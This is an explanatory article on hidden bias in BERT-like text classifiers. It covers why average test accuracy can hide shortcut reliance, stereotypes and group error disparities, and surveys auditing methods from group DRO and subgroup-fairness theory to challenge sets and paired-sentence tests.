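# Hidden bias in BERT-like language models: what test accuracy misses and how to search representations and weights

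## BERT, test accuracy and three meanings of bias

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers released in October 2018. It is an encoder that turns text into lists of numbers, which other software can use to sort, compare or search texts. It does not write prose as a chatbot does. Developers have since built many models with the same basic design for jobs like sorting reviews, flagging abusive comments and ranking search results. They usually judge such a model by its accuracy on a held-out test set of labelled examples, which are kept out of training but usually come from the same source as the training data. A model can score well on this test and still rely on irrelevant cues, encode stereotypes or fail much more often on some groups of inputs than on others. Researchers look for these hidden biases in a model's outputs, in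 the intermediate numbers it computes and in its weights.

### From masked words to a label

BERT learns in two stages. The first, pretraining, needs no human labels. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) split about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia into tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 30,000). They picked 15% of the token positions at random and trained the model to predict the original token at each one. They replaced the original with a special mask token at 80% of the chosen positions and with a random token at 10%, and left it unchanged at the remaining 10%. They didn't use the mask token every time because it never appears in the texts the model handles later. BERT is called "bidirectional" because it can use words on both sides of a position to make its prediction. Devlin and colleagues also trained BERT to tell whether one passage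 followed another in the source text, a task that later encoders mostly dropped.

The second stage, fine-tuning, adapts the model to a task. A developer adds one small layer on top and trains on labelled examples. If the task has K labels and the model represents each token with H numbers, the new layer has K × H weights. For a two-way decision with BERT-base, the smaller of the two original models, that is 2 × 768 = 1,536 new weights beside about 110 million old ones. Training adjusts all of them, so a fairly small labelled dataset can change the whole model. Fine-tuning is quick enough that anyone starting from the pretrained model could reproduce each of the BERT paper's results in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a specialised Google processor.

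The Hugging Face tutorial *Behind the pipeline* shows how a model turns the sentence "I hate this so much!" into numbers. The model is DistilBERT, a smaller copy of BERT, fine-tuned to label snippets of film reviews as positive or negative. The tokenizer splits the sentence into six tokens, including the exclamation mark, adds a classification marker at the start and a separator at the end, and replaces each of the resulting eight tokens with an integer. "Hate" becomes 5223. The first layer looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each integer and combines it with information about position. Each later layer recomputes every vector from a weighted mixture of all eight, so the vector for "hate" also depends on "so much".

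What leaves the last layer is still eight vectors of 768 numbers. In BERT-style classification the added layer reads only the first of them, the one at the classification marker, and turns it into one score per label. Here the scores are 4.1692 for negative and −3.3464 for positive. A standard function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$P(\text{negative}) = \frac{e^{4.1692}}{e^{4.1692} + e^{-3.3464}} \approx 0.9995$$

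The model outputs the label with the higher probability, in this case "negative", which is right.

Test accuracy repeats this for every example in the held-out set and counts the matches. With $n$ examples, true labels $y_i$ and predicted labels $\hat{y}_i$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The formula keeps very little. A correct answer at 0.51 counts as much as one at 0.9995, and every mistake costs the same whatever its cause. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, the film-review dataset behind the example above, and tested it on 10,103 held-out snippets. Average accuracy was 94.49% over three training runs that differed only in the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. That works out at about 557 mistakes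 per run. The score alone gives no hint whether those 557 are scattered or pile up in one kind of review.

### Encoders in 2026

Larger generative models, which produce text one token at a time from left to right, are far more capable overall, but encoders are still used for narrower work, mostly because they are cheap to run. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) still calls them the workhorse of production language processing, although its authors work for a company that builds encoders. BERT-base alone had 90 million downloads from Hugging Face in March 2025, according to *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025). Hugging Face's *BERT community* page showed 41.8 million for the main English version in June 2026, without stating the period. Downloads measure use only loosely, but counts this high make it clear that the eight-year-old model is still used.

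BERT's successors are better, though not dramatically so on classification. The best known, ModernBERT (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024, *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*), was trained on 2 trillion tokens and accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for BERT. The standard benchmark for these models is GLUE, a collection of English tasks such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) report GLUE averages for base-size encoders of 84.7 for BERT, 88.4 for ModernBERT, 88.9 for the Ettin encoder of Weller and colleagues, and 89.5 for their own model. They also trained encoders on up to 8.8 trillion tokens and found that task scores stopped rising after 1 to 2 trillion, though the models kept getting better at filling in masked words. A generative model they tested alongside kept improving.

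Encoders are still better than generative models of the same size at sorting text into categories. Weller and colleagues trained matched pairs of encoders and generative models on the same data with the same recipe. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, an encoder with 400 million weights beat a generative model with 1 billion, even after the larger model had further training on an encoder-style objective.

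BERT-like models have mixed results against much bigger commercial models. Valdes Gonzalez compared fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, using macro F1 (a relative of accuracy that gives each label equal weight). On news topics, RoBERTa, a retrained BERT from 2019, scored 94.6 and the best generative model 91.4. On full-length film reviews, Claude scored higher, 96.5 to 94.8. Classifying a million film reviews cost about $33 with RoBERTa and $1,175 with Claude. Newer generative models may well have caught up on news topics, but such a large difference in running costs is harder to eliminate.

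### Shortcut bias, social bias and error disparity

People who call a model "biased" can mean quite different things, and a test for one can miss the others.

Shortcut bias is reliance on a cue that predicts the label in the data but is not what the task is about. Suppose that in some collection of film reviews, exclamation marks appear mostly in negative ones. A model could then label "I hate this so much!" correctly because of the punctuation, and its answer would count as correct when accuracy is calculated. Held-out reviews from the same collection have the same pattern, so the shortcut works on them too. But a model using it would wrongly label "I love this so much!" as negative. A set of examples chosen so that a shortcut gives the wrong label is called a challenge set.

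Social bias is a systematic association or difference in treatment tied to a group such as a gender, race or religion. Hugging Face's *Bias and limitations* gives an example from the original BERT, before any fine-tuning. The model's five most likely words to complete "This man works as a ..." were lawyer, carpenter, doctor, waiter and mechanic. For a woman, they were nurse, waitress, teacher, maid and prostitute. BERT learned these associations from Wikipedia and books, not from an indiscriminate scrape of the web. One pair of sentences illustrates the bias but does not measure it, and the example uses the word-filling layer, which a classifier no longer uses. According to the tutorial, fine-tuning will not remove the bias. This is plausible, but the example does not test it, and the effect of such associations on a fine-tuned model's decisions has to be measured separately.

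Error disparity is a difference in error rates between groups of inputs. Here the definition needs some care, because there is more than one error rate. Take a classifier that flags toxic comments, and compare comments that mention a religion with comments that don't. The numbers are invented:

| | No religion mentioned | Religion mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 500 | 500 |
| Toxic comments flagged | 460 | 490 |
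| Harmless comments | 500 | 500 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 10 | 40 |
| True positive rate | 92% | 98% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

The model's accuracy is 95% overall and in each group. But it flags harmless comments four times as often when they mention a religion, and it misses toxic comments four times as often when they don't (8% against 2%). Comparing accuracy between groups would not have revealed this.

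Equalized odds is a criterion that does pick it up. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced it as a condition of independence: once the true label is known, the prediction should carry no further information about the group. For a yes-or-no prediction $\hat{Y}$, true label $Y$ and two groups $A = 0$ and $A = 1$, this means

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

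The equation compares the groups' true positive rates when $y = 1$ and their false positive rates when $y = 0$. The classifier in the table fails both comparisons. A classifier that makes no mistakes always passes, even if toxic comments are more common in one group, because the criterion allows the rate of toxic predictions to differ between groups as much as the rate of toxic labels does.

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) lists equality of accuracy as a separate criterion from equalized odds, and a classifier can satisfy either one without the other. Suppose a classifier satisfies equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% in both groups. If half the comments in one group are toxic, accuracy there is 94%. If a tenth of the comments in the other group are toxic, accuracy there is 97.2%. The 2016 paper's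 remark that equalized odds makes accuracy equally high in all demographics is therefore true for toxic comments and harmless comments taken separately, but not always for all comments together.

One kind of bias can also lead to another. If toxic comments in the training data often mention a religion, the mention becomes a shortcut, and a model that uses it may show the disparity in the table. That disparity would also be a social bias, since it changes how the system treats people who write about their faith. But the three kinds don't always occur together. For example, a shortcut based on exclamation marks may harm no social group.

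"Bias" also has a fourth, unrelated meaning. A layer in a neural network typically multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then adds a fixed vector, $Wx + b$, and engineers call $b$ the bias term. Warner and colleagues removed these terms from nearly all of ModernBERT, keeping one in the final layer that predicts masked words, to use more of the model's weights elsewhere. The change wasn't meant to make the model fairer, and there is no particular reason to expect that it did.

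### Inputs, representations and weights

Researchers can search for hidden bias in three spaces. Input space is the set of all texts someone could give the model. Representation space contains the activation vectors that the model computes from those texts, with each text as a point. In BERT-base, the vector at the classification marker after the last layer has 768 coordinates, and every earlier layer has its own space. Parameter space is the set of all possible weight settings. For BERT-base, it has about 110 million dimensions, and a trained model is a single point in it.

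When a user types a new sentence, the model maps it to a new point in representation space, but the model's position in parameter space stays the same. Training changes that position, which shifts every sentence's representation. The three BERT models that Valdes Gonzalez fine-tuned on SST-2 are three points in parameter space. Each model represents a given sentence at a different position, and the 768 coordinates may not mean the same thing in each model.

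Strictly, "parameter space" refers only to weights, so a biased region of it is a set of possible models. Many people use the term more loosely for the learned representation, where a biased region can mean a cluster of similar inputs that the model gets wrong. Finding such a cluster takes one model and many texts, whereas mapping a region of weights takes many models, or many altered copies of one.

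Park and colleagues measured both representations and weights in a study unrelated to bias. They compared encoders trained on texts with few masked words to encoders trained on texts with many. They estimated how many dimensions the models' text vectors really occupy, and found that the number tended to rise with the share of masked words. They also inspected the weight matrices directly, without running any text through the models, and found that the tables of input vectors were almost identical across models while the final word-predicting layers had clearly different shapes.

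### Black-box and white-box access

The searches an auditor can carry out depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs but can't see activations or weights. This is enough to fill in every cell of the toxicity table, given labelled comments sorted by group, and to test whether editing a sentence changes the model's label. But the auditor can't distinguish between two models that give the same outputs on every text they try, even if one of the models relies on punctuation.

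White-box access is the ability to read and change a model's activations and weights. An auditor with this access can train a probe, a small classifier meant to predict a property, such as the writer's gender, from the activations. The auditor can also use steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations to see whether the output changes. Other options are to edit individual weights or compare the weights of several training runs.

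Valdes Gonzalez writes that the owner of a fine-tuned encoder can inspect its files, keep them under version control and restore them, and that the encoder gives a probability for every label. A commercial model behind an online interface, by contrast, typically returns only an answer, or a likelihood score that may not be comparable between versions. The provider can also change the model at any time, so an audit may describe a version that is no longer in use a month later.

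Shortcuts originate in the training data, which is not always published with a model's weights. Warner and colleagues published ModernBERT's weights and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, but not the texts it learned from. Weller and colleagues released everything for Ettin, including 236 checkpoints per model and the training texts in the order each model processed them. Both releases allow an auditor to find the checkpoint at which an association grew stronger, but only Ettin's allows the auditor to read the text that the model processed just before.

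## What an average score can and cannot rule out

An average score sets some limit on how badly a model can do on a group of inputs. The limit depends on the overall error rate and the group's share of the test set.

### The largest error an average allows

Divide a test set into groups that don't overlap. Let $p_g$ be the share of items in group $g$, and $e_g$ the error rate there. The overall error rate is

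$$E = \sum_g p_g e_g$$

No term in the sum can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total, and $p_g e_g \le E$. Since an error rate also can't exceed 1,

$$e_g \le \min\left(1, \frac{E}{p_g}\right)$$

Take a test set of 20,000 items and a model with 95% accuracy, which means 1,000 mistakes.

| Items in the group | Share | Highest possible error in the group | Accuracy on all other items in that case |
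|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 10% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 400 | 2% | 100% | 96.9% |

In the last row the model gets all 400 items in the group wrong. That leaves 600 mistakes among the other 19,600 items, an accuracy of 96.9%.

If a model's average accuracy is 95%, it can be wrong on at most 10% of any group that makes up half the test set, but it could be wrong on every item in a group that makes up 5% or less. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10% in the group of 400, overall accuracy would have to reach 99.8%. The formula gives the worst possible error rate for a group, which isn't necessarily a likely one. To find the actual rate, someone has to sort the test items into groups and count the mistakes in each.

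### Shortcuts and test sets from the same source

Shortcuts are one reason a model's mistakes can be concentrated in one kind of input. Suppose exclamation marks predict the correct label for 90% of the reviews in a collection. A model that uses only exclamation marks will score about 90% on a test set drawn at random from that collection, but it will be wrong on every review where they predict the wrong label. A larger test set from the same collection would only give a more precise estimate of the 90%.

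A model that uses both the cue and the words of the review is harder to spot. Suppose it is right on 98% of the reviews where the cue holds and on 68% of the counterexamples. Its test accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%. A second model that ignores punctuation and is right on 95% of both kinds has the same score. If a customer uses both models on reviews where the exclamation-mark cue holds only half the time, the first model's accuracy drops to 83% and the second's stays at 95%.

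In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) draws on older work on software reliability. A benchmark result can support a claim about reliability for particular users if the sampling matches how they will use the system, or if someone can justify generalizing from the sample to that use. A random split of one collection meets the first condition only for users whose texts resemble the collection.

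Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured how a known cue affects BERT. They used MultiNLI, the MNLI test mentioned earlier, which labels each pair of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" appear disproportionately often in contradictions because of how crowd workers wrote the sentences. Sagawa and colleagues divided the pairs into six groups by label and by whether they contained such a word. The smallest group, pairs with a negation word where the second sentence does follow, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training items, or 0.7%.

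BERT scored 82.5% on average but 65.7% on its worst group, where its error rate was about twice the overall rate. This gap alone doesn't prove that BERT relied on negation words, since a model can also do badly on a group because the group's sentences are hard or rare in the training set.

Sagawa and colleagues then changed the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the labels. Their alternative, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

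$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $L_g$ for the average loss in group $g$. At first this made almost no difference. BERT has enough weights to fit nearly every training item in every group, so there was hardly any worst-group loss left to reduce. The new objective only worked when they also stopped training after a small number of passes through the data.

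| Training | Worst group, training items | Worst group, test items | Average, test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, to convergence | 99.9% | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 99.0% | 66.4% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 78.6% | 66.0% | 82.8% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 83.3% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

The same architecture reached 77.7% accuracy on its worst group with the same training data, so a good part of the original gap came from how BERT had learned the task rather than from unanswerable sentences. A developer choosing by average accuracy would rank the model in the table's bottom row last. Its average accuracy is 1.4 points lower than that of ordinary training stopped early, but its worst-group accuracy is 11.7 points higher.

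### Groups that nobody has labelled

Group DRO needs a group label for every training item. Sagawa and colleagues could supply these labels because earlier research had already found the problem with negation words, but often nobody knows which groups to look at.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term hidden stratification for data that contains unrecognised subsets which may affect a model's performance. Their clearest case is a chest X-ray classifier. The public dataset has 112,120 images labelled for 14 conditions, including collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain in the image. A drain is the usual treatment, so its presence means a doctor has already found the problem.

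The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and 80% had one. The researchers compared the groups by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. The overall figure closely matched the one the model's original developers had published, but the model did worse on untreated patients, who are in danger and for whom a detector would be most useful.

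This is a different kind of network from BERT, but the arithmetic applies to text as well as images. A text classifier also has hidden groups, such as sarcastic reviews labeled "positive" that nobody has marked as sarcastic.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding such groups. Experts can list the subtypes they can think of and label the test set accordingly, but this is slow and misses any others. They can also look for a pattern in the mistakes, as the radiologist did, though a rare subtype may produce too few mistakes for anyone to notice. Finally, an algorithm can search for clusters of errors. Later work, such as *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), developed this approach into automated slice discovery.

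Sorting the test set by the information that comes with it is the easiest option, but often not enough. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes such sorting as still the standard approach in medical imaging, and notes that it misses any failure tied to a feature absent from the clinical records. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise notes that failures don't always correspond to the information developers have.

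### How many items a group needs

Even with the right labels, a group may be too small to measure. If a model gets a fraction $\hat{p}$ of $n$ items right, a rough 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy on such items is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

The standard 95% confidence interval for 90% accuracy is 87.1% to 92.9% with 400 items and 81.7% to 98.3% with 50. The standard formula is somewhat optimistic for small groups, and the more careful Wilson interval for 50 items is 78.6% to 95.7%. An auditor with 50 items from a group therefore can't tell whether the model does as well on that group as everywhere else or has four times the error rate. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many items.

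Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip-fracture detector, which found 98.1% of 643 fractures overall. The rate was 90.0% for 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% for 81 fractures of the femoral neck, both low enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. For 29 fractures just below the hip joint's bony prominences, the rate was 95.7%, which the researchers did not find significantly worse than the overall rate. In a group that small, one missed fracture changes the rate by 3.4 points, more than the 2.4-point gap.

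A perfect score on a small group is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent items is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model makes no mistakes on 50 test items, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. With 400 items, that upper limit falls to about 0.75%. Showing that the error rate is below 1% for every group takes roughly 300 items from each group, all without a mistake.

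### Combinations of groups

The number of groups grows quickly when an auditor combines attributes, but checking each attribute separately can miss bias. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which race and gender are independent and each divides the population evenly. A classifier that accepts only black men and white women accepts half of each gender and half of each race, but it rejects all black women and all white men.

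The example is artificial, but Kearns and colleagues found similar, less extreme violations when they applied standard methods to real datasets. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, reports that in later experiments, common techniques for making classifiers fairer also often produced classifiers that met the fairness condition for each attribute alone but violated it substantially for combinations of attributes.

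With $d$ yes-or-no attributes there are $2^d$ combinations. Ten attributes give 1,024 groups, so a test set of 20,000 items has about 20 per group on average, and fewer for the rare ones. Zero mistakes on 20 items is still compatible with an error rate of almost 14%. An auditor who runs a separate test at the 5% level on each of the 1,024 groups should expect about 51 false alarms from a model that treats them all alike. Text can have far more groups, since BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 450 million of the form "texts that contain both of these tokens".

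The groups that count must be limited because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier fails completely on the group made up of its own mistakes. They therefore fix a family of simply defined groups in advance and multiply each group's disparity by its share of the population. A group with a 2% share and a 50-point gap in acceptance rates counts as much as a group with a 50% share and a 2-point gap. With this weighting, the number of items needed to estimate the measure for all $2^d$ groups at once grows only in proportion to $d$, but a serious failure in a very small group barely changes the measure.

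### Why searching for the worst group is hard

Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfair group is essentially the same computational problem as weak agnostic learning. In that problem, the goal is to find a rule from a given family that predicts labels slightly better than guessing, without assuming that any rule in the family fits them well.

Suppose a classifier flags half of all comments. One group writes 20% of the comments, and the classifier flags 70% of that group's comments and therefore 45% of everyone else's. Someone who knows only whether each commenter belongs to the group can guess "flagged" for members and "not flagged" for everyone else, and will be right 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 55% = 58% of the time. Membership in a group with an unusual flagging rate therefore helps predict the classifier's decisions. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions better than chance identifies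 a group (or its complement) with an unusual flagging rate. To audit false positive rates, the auditor applies the same method to harmless comments only.

Learning theorists had already shown that weak agnostic learning is hard for quite simple families of rules, including conjunctions, such as "female and over 60 and Muslim", and halfspaces. A halfspace contains everyone whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds a cut-off. Kearns and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can solve every auditing problem for these families in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

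Their theorem depends on "standard complexity-theoretic intractability assumptions", which they don't name. This matters more now because in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted one well-known assumption of this type, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) discussed the result in "The Exponential Time Refutation".

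The auditing result doesn't appear to need the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Kearns and colleagues build on results like *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010), which proves that finding a halfspace that labels even slightly more than half of the examples correctly is NP-hard, even when some conjunction labels almost all of them correctly. NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ NP (or, for randomized algorithms, if a closely related conjecture holds). P ≠ NP is a weaker assumption than the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and it is still open because the new 3-SAT algorithms are faster than exponential but not polynomial.

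According to *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015), NP-hardness was known only for algorithms that must return a halfspace. Hardness results for algorithms that may return any rule rested on other assumptions, such as that certain random logic formulas are hard to refute. But under Kearns and colleagues' definition, an auditor must name a group from the chosen family, so the restricted case seems to be the relevant one. The refutation does remove one way to derive stronger claims from NP-hardness about how far beyond polynomial time an audit must go.

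Better-behaved data makes the problem only partly easier. Hsu (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, found an efficient approximate method for normally distributed data when the groups are halfspaces with a cut-off at zero. If the attributes are centred on zero, each of those groups contains half the population, so the method can't find a small minority. For halfspaces in general, Hsu proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee anything useful, under cryptographic assumptions separate from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends the hardness results to halfspaces with a cut-off at zero, which limits how precise an efficient audit can be even for those groups.

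The theorem describes the worst case for families of groups too large to list, so searching can still work in practice. A computer can check all 1,024 combinations of ten attributes almost instantly. For larger families, Kearns and colleagues used ordinary regression to search a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, and it found unfairly treated groups well enough to train a fairer classifier. Anyone can confirm a disparity found this way by counting, but if the search finds none, it may still have missed one.

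### Averages over attempts and wordings

Averages can also hide inconsistent answers to nearly the same question. Google researchers tested generative models for this in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), using 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photo have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Under the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it solves all four variants across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

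The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Each of the five solved every family at least once in four attempts, so they could do the tasks, but on average they solved only 85.8% of families consistently, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved consistently ran from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

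Some of this drop comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, meets that requirement only 88.5% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept an easy starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the scores don't measure how often a model will fail on everyday requests. They do show that a model can score near 100% on single tries and still fail regularly for someone who needs the right answer every time.

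Two models with the same average score can differ a lot in how much their accuracy depends on the way questions are presented. In *Measured or Real?* (2026), two small generative models both averaged about 61% on a set of school science questions. But across 32 ways of presenting the questions, one model's accuracy varied by 26 points and the other's by 8.

A fine-tuned BERT classifier normally returns the same label for the same text, so running it again on that text reveals nothing new, but changing a few words might reveal something.

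## Testing a black-box model with altered and paired inputs

An auditor with black-box access can look for shortcuts using challenge sets, and for social bias using pairs of texts that differ only in a name or pronoun. The paired tests often don't need correct labels.

### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

HANS is a challenge set for MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. In MNLI, when every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second usually follows. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) found 2,158 training pairs that fit this pattern and 261 that contradict it. A model can therefore get most such pairs right by matching words and ignoring their order.

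HANS tests three forms of this shortcut. In each example below, the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but a model using the shortcut would predict that it does.

| Shortcut | Rule | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Accept any sentence made of words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | Accept any unbroken run of words from the first | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
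| Constituent | Accept any complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate 10,000 pairs for each shortcut. Each shortcut gives the right answer for half of its pairs and the wrong answer for the rest.

BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on the ordinary test set. On the HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, it scored 95% for lexical overlap, 99% for subsequences and 98% for constituents. Where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, it scored 16%, 4% and 16%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. BERT almost always answered "follows", but this is visible only when the scores are split by correct answer, because the average over all HANS pairs is about 55%, close to chance.

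The difficulty of the sentences alone probably doesn't explain BERT's errors. Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample, compared with their usual 92% on MNLI, though three trained linguists scored 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or not (77%), whereas nearly all of BERT's errors were in the same direction. BERT also scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". Earlier work had found that BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, so McCoy and colleagues think it could probably tell subjects from objects but had learned too little from MNLI about when the difference matters.

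Retraining supports this view. Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, an increase of about 8%, raised BERT's accuracy to nearly 100% on every part of HANS and left it at 84% on MNLI. When some templates were left out of training to check whether BERT had just memorised them, it did well on several of the unseen templates and scored 0% on others. On a separate set of sentences comparing two things, accuracy on cases where word overlap suggests the wrong answer rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. A model trained on a challenge set can therefore pass it and still use the shortcut elsewhere.

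### PAWS-QQP and CheckList

The same shortcut appears when models decide whether two questions mean the same thing. For *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built difficult pairs by swapping words within real sentences, as in "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". Five people judged each pair. The sentences for PAWS-QQP came from Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a large collection of questions from the website Quora.

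*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports that BERT's accuracy was 91.3% on QQP and 32.2% on the 677 PAWS-QQP test pairs. In *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (2020), BERT scored 32.9%, and a simple model that ignores most word order scored 28.2%. Only about 31% of PAWS-QQP pairs have the same meaning, so a model that always answers "same" would score about as badly. Zhang and colleagues found that adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy to 85% without hurting its QQP score.

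HANS and PAWS each target one suspected shortcut. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a broader framework with three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a small labelled set for one skill, such as understanding "not good" in a review. In an invariance test, the auditor makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as a typo or a new place name, and checks that the predicted label stays the same. In a directional expectation test, the change should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "I hated the ending" to a review shouldn't make its predicted label more positive. The last two types compare outputs with each other, so they work on unlabelled text. According to *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), CheckList exposed weaknesses in how commercial models handled negation and small changes to the input.

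### Paired sentences for social bias

A paired test for social bias is usually an invariance test in which the auditor changes only a name, pronoun or group term. Winogender, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are well-known test sets built around such comparisons, but their scores measure different things.

Winogender tests whether a model can identify whom a pronoun refers to. In "The engineer told the customer that she had finished the repair", "she" is the engineer. The auditor replaces "she" with "he" and "they" and counts how often the model's answer changes. If the model links "he" to the engineer but "she" to the customer, the pronoun's gender affected its answer.

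StereoSet offers three ways to continue or complete a text. Van der Wal (2026), in *Taking a Step Back*, gives the example "Girls tend to be more soft/determined/fish than boys", where the options are a stereotype, its opposite and nonsense. The stereotype score $s$ is the percentage of items where the model prefers the stereotype to its opposite, and 50 is ideal. The language score $l$ is the percentage of comparisons where it prefers a meaningful option to the nonsense. A combined score rewards both:

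$$l \times \frac{\min(s,\, 100 - s)}{50}$$

A model with $l = 90$ and $s = 60$ scores 72, and one that chooses at random scores 50. But the stereotype score is an average, so a model that prefers the stereotype in 80% of items about one group and in 20% of an equal number of items about another also gets the ideal stereotype score of 50.

CrowS-Pairs has pairs of sentences that differ only in the words for a group, such as a discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female/male astrophysicist". The score is the percentage of pairs where the model finds the more stereotypical version more probable, and 50 is again ideal. BERT doesn't directly give a probability for a whole sentence, so the auditor masks each shared word in turn and adds up the log probabilities of the original words:

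$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_{u \in U} \log P(u \mid U \setminus u,\, M)$$

Here $U$ is the set of words the two sentences share, and $M$ is the set of words that differ. The sum leaves out the words in $M$ so that the sentence with "male" doesn't score higher just because "male" is more common than "female".

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs usually test a model's word predictions. To test a fine-tuned classifier, an auditor needs paired inputs from the classifier's own task, such as job applications, mortgage applications or news reports.

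### Paired news sentences in five financial models

Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026), in *Towards a More Efficient Bias Detection in Financial Language Models*, tested three encoders and two generative models that label financial news as positive, negative or neutral. They used a dictionary of substitutions to make 125,161 pairs from 16,969 real sentences. Some edits changed one attribute (gender, race or a physical characteristic) and others changed two at once. They counted any change in label as bias.

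| Model | Type | Label changes, one attribute | Label changes, two attributes | Two-attribute cases that single edits miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | Encoder | 0.58% | 0.75% | 30% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Encoder | 0.60% | 0.75% | 30% |
| DistilRoBERTa | Encoder | 0.60% | 0.75% | 30% |
| FinMA | Generative | 3.99% | 3.23% | 4% |
| FinGPT | Generative | 6.05% | 5.97% | 31% |

The last column shows why it is useful to test changes to two attributes together. For four of the five models, about 30% of the label changes found this way did not appear when either attribute changed alone.

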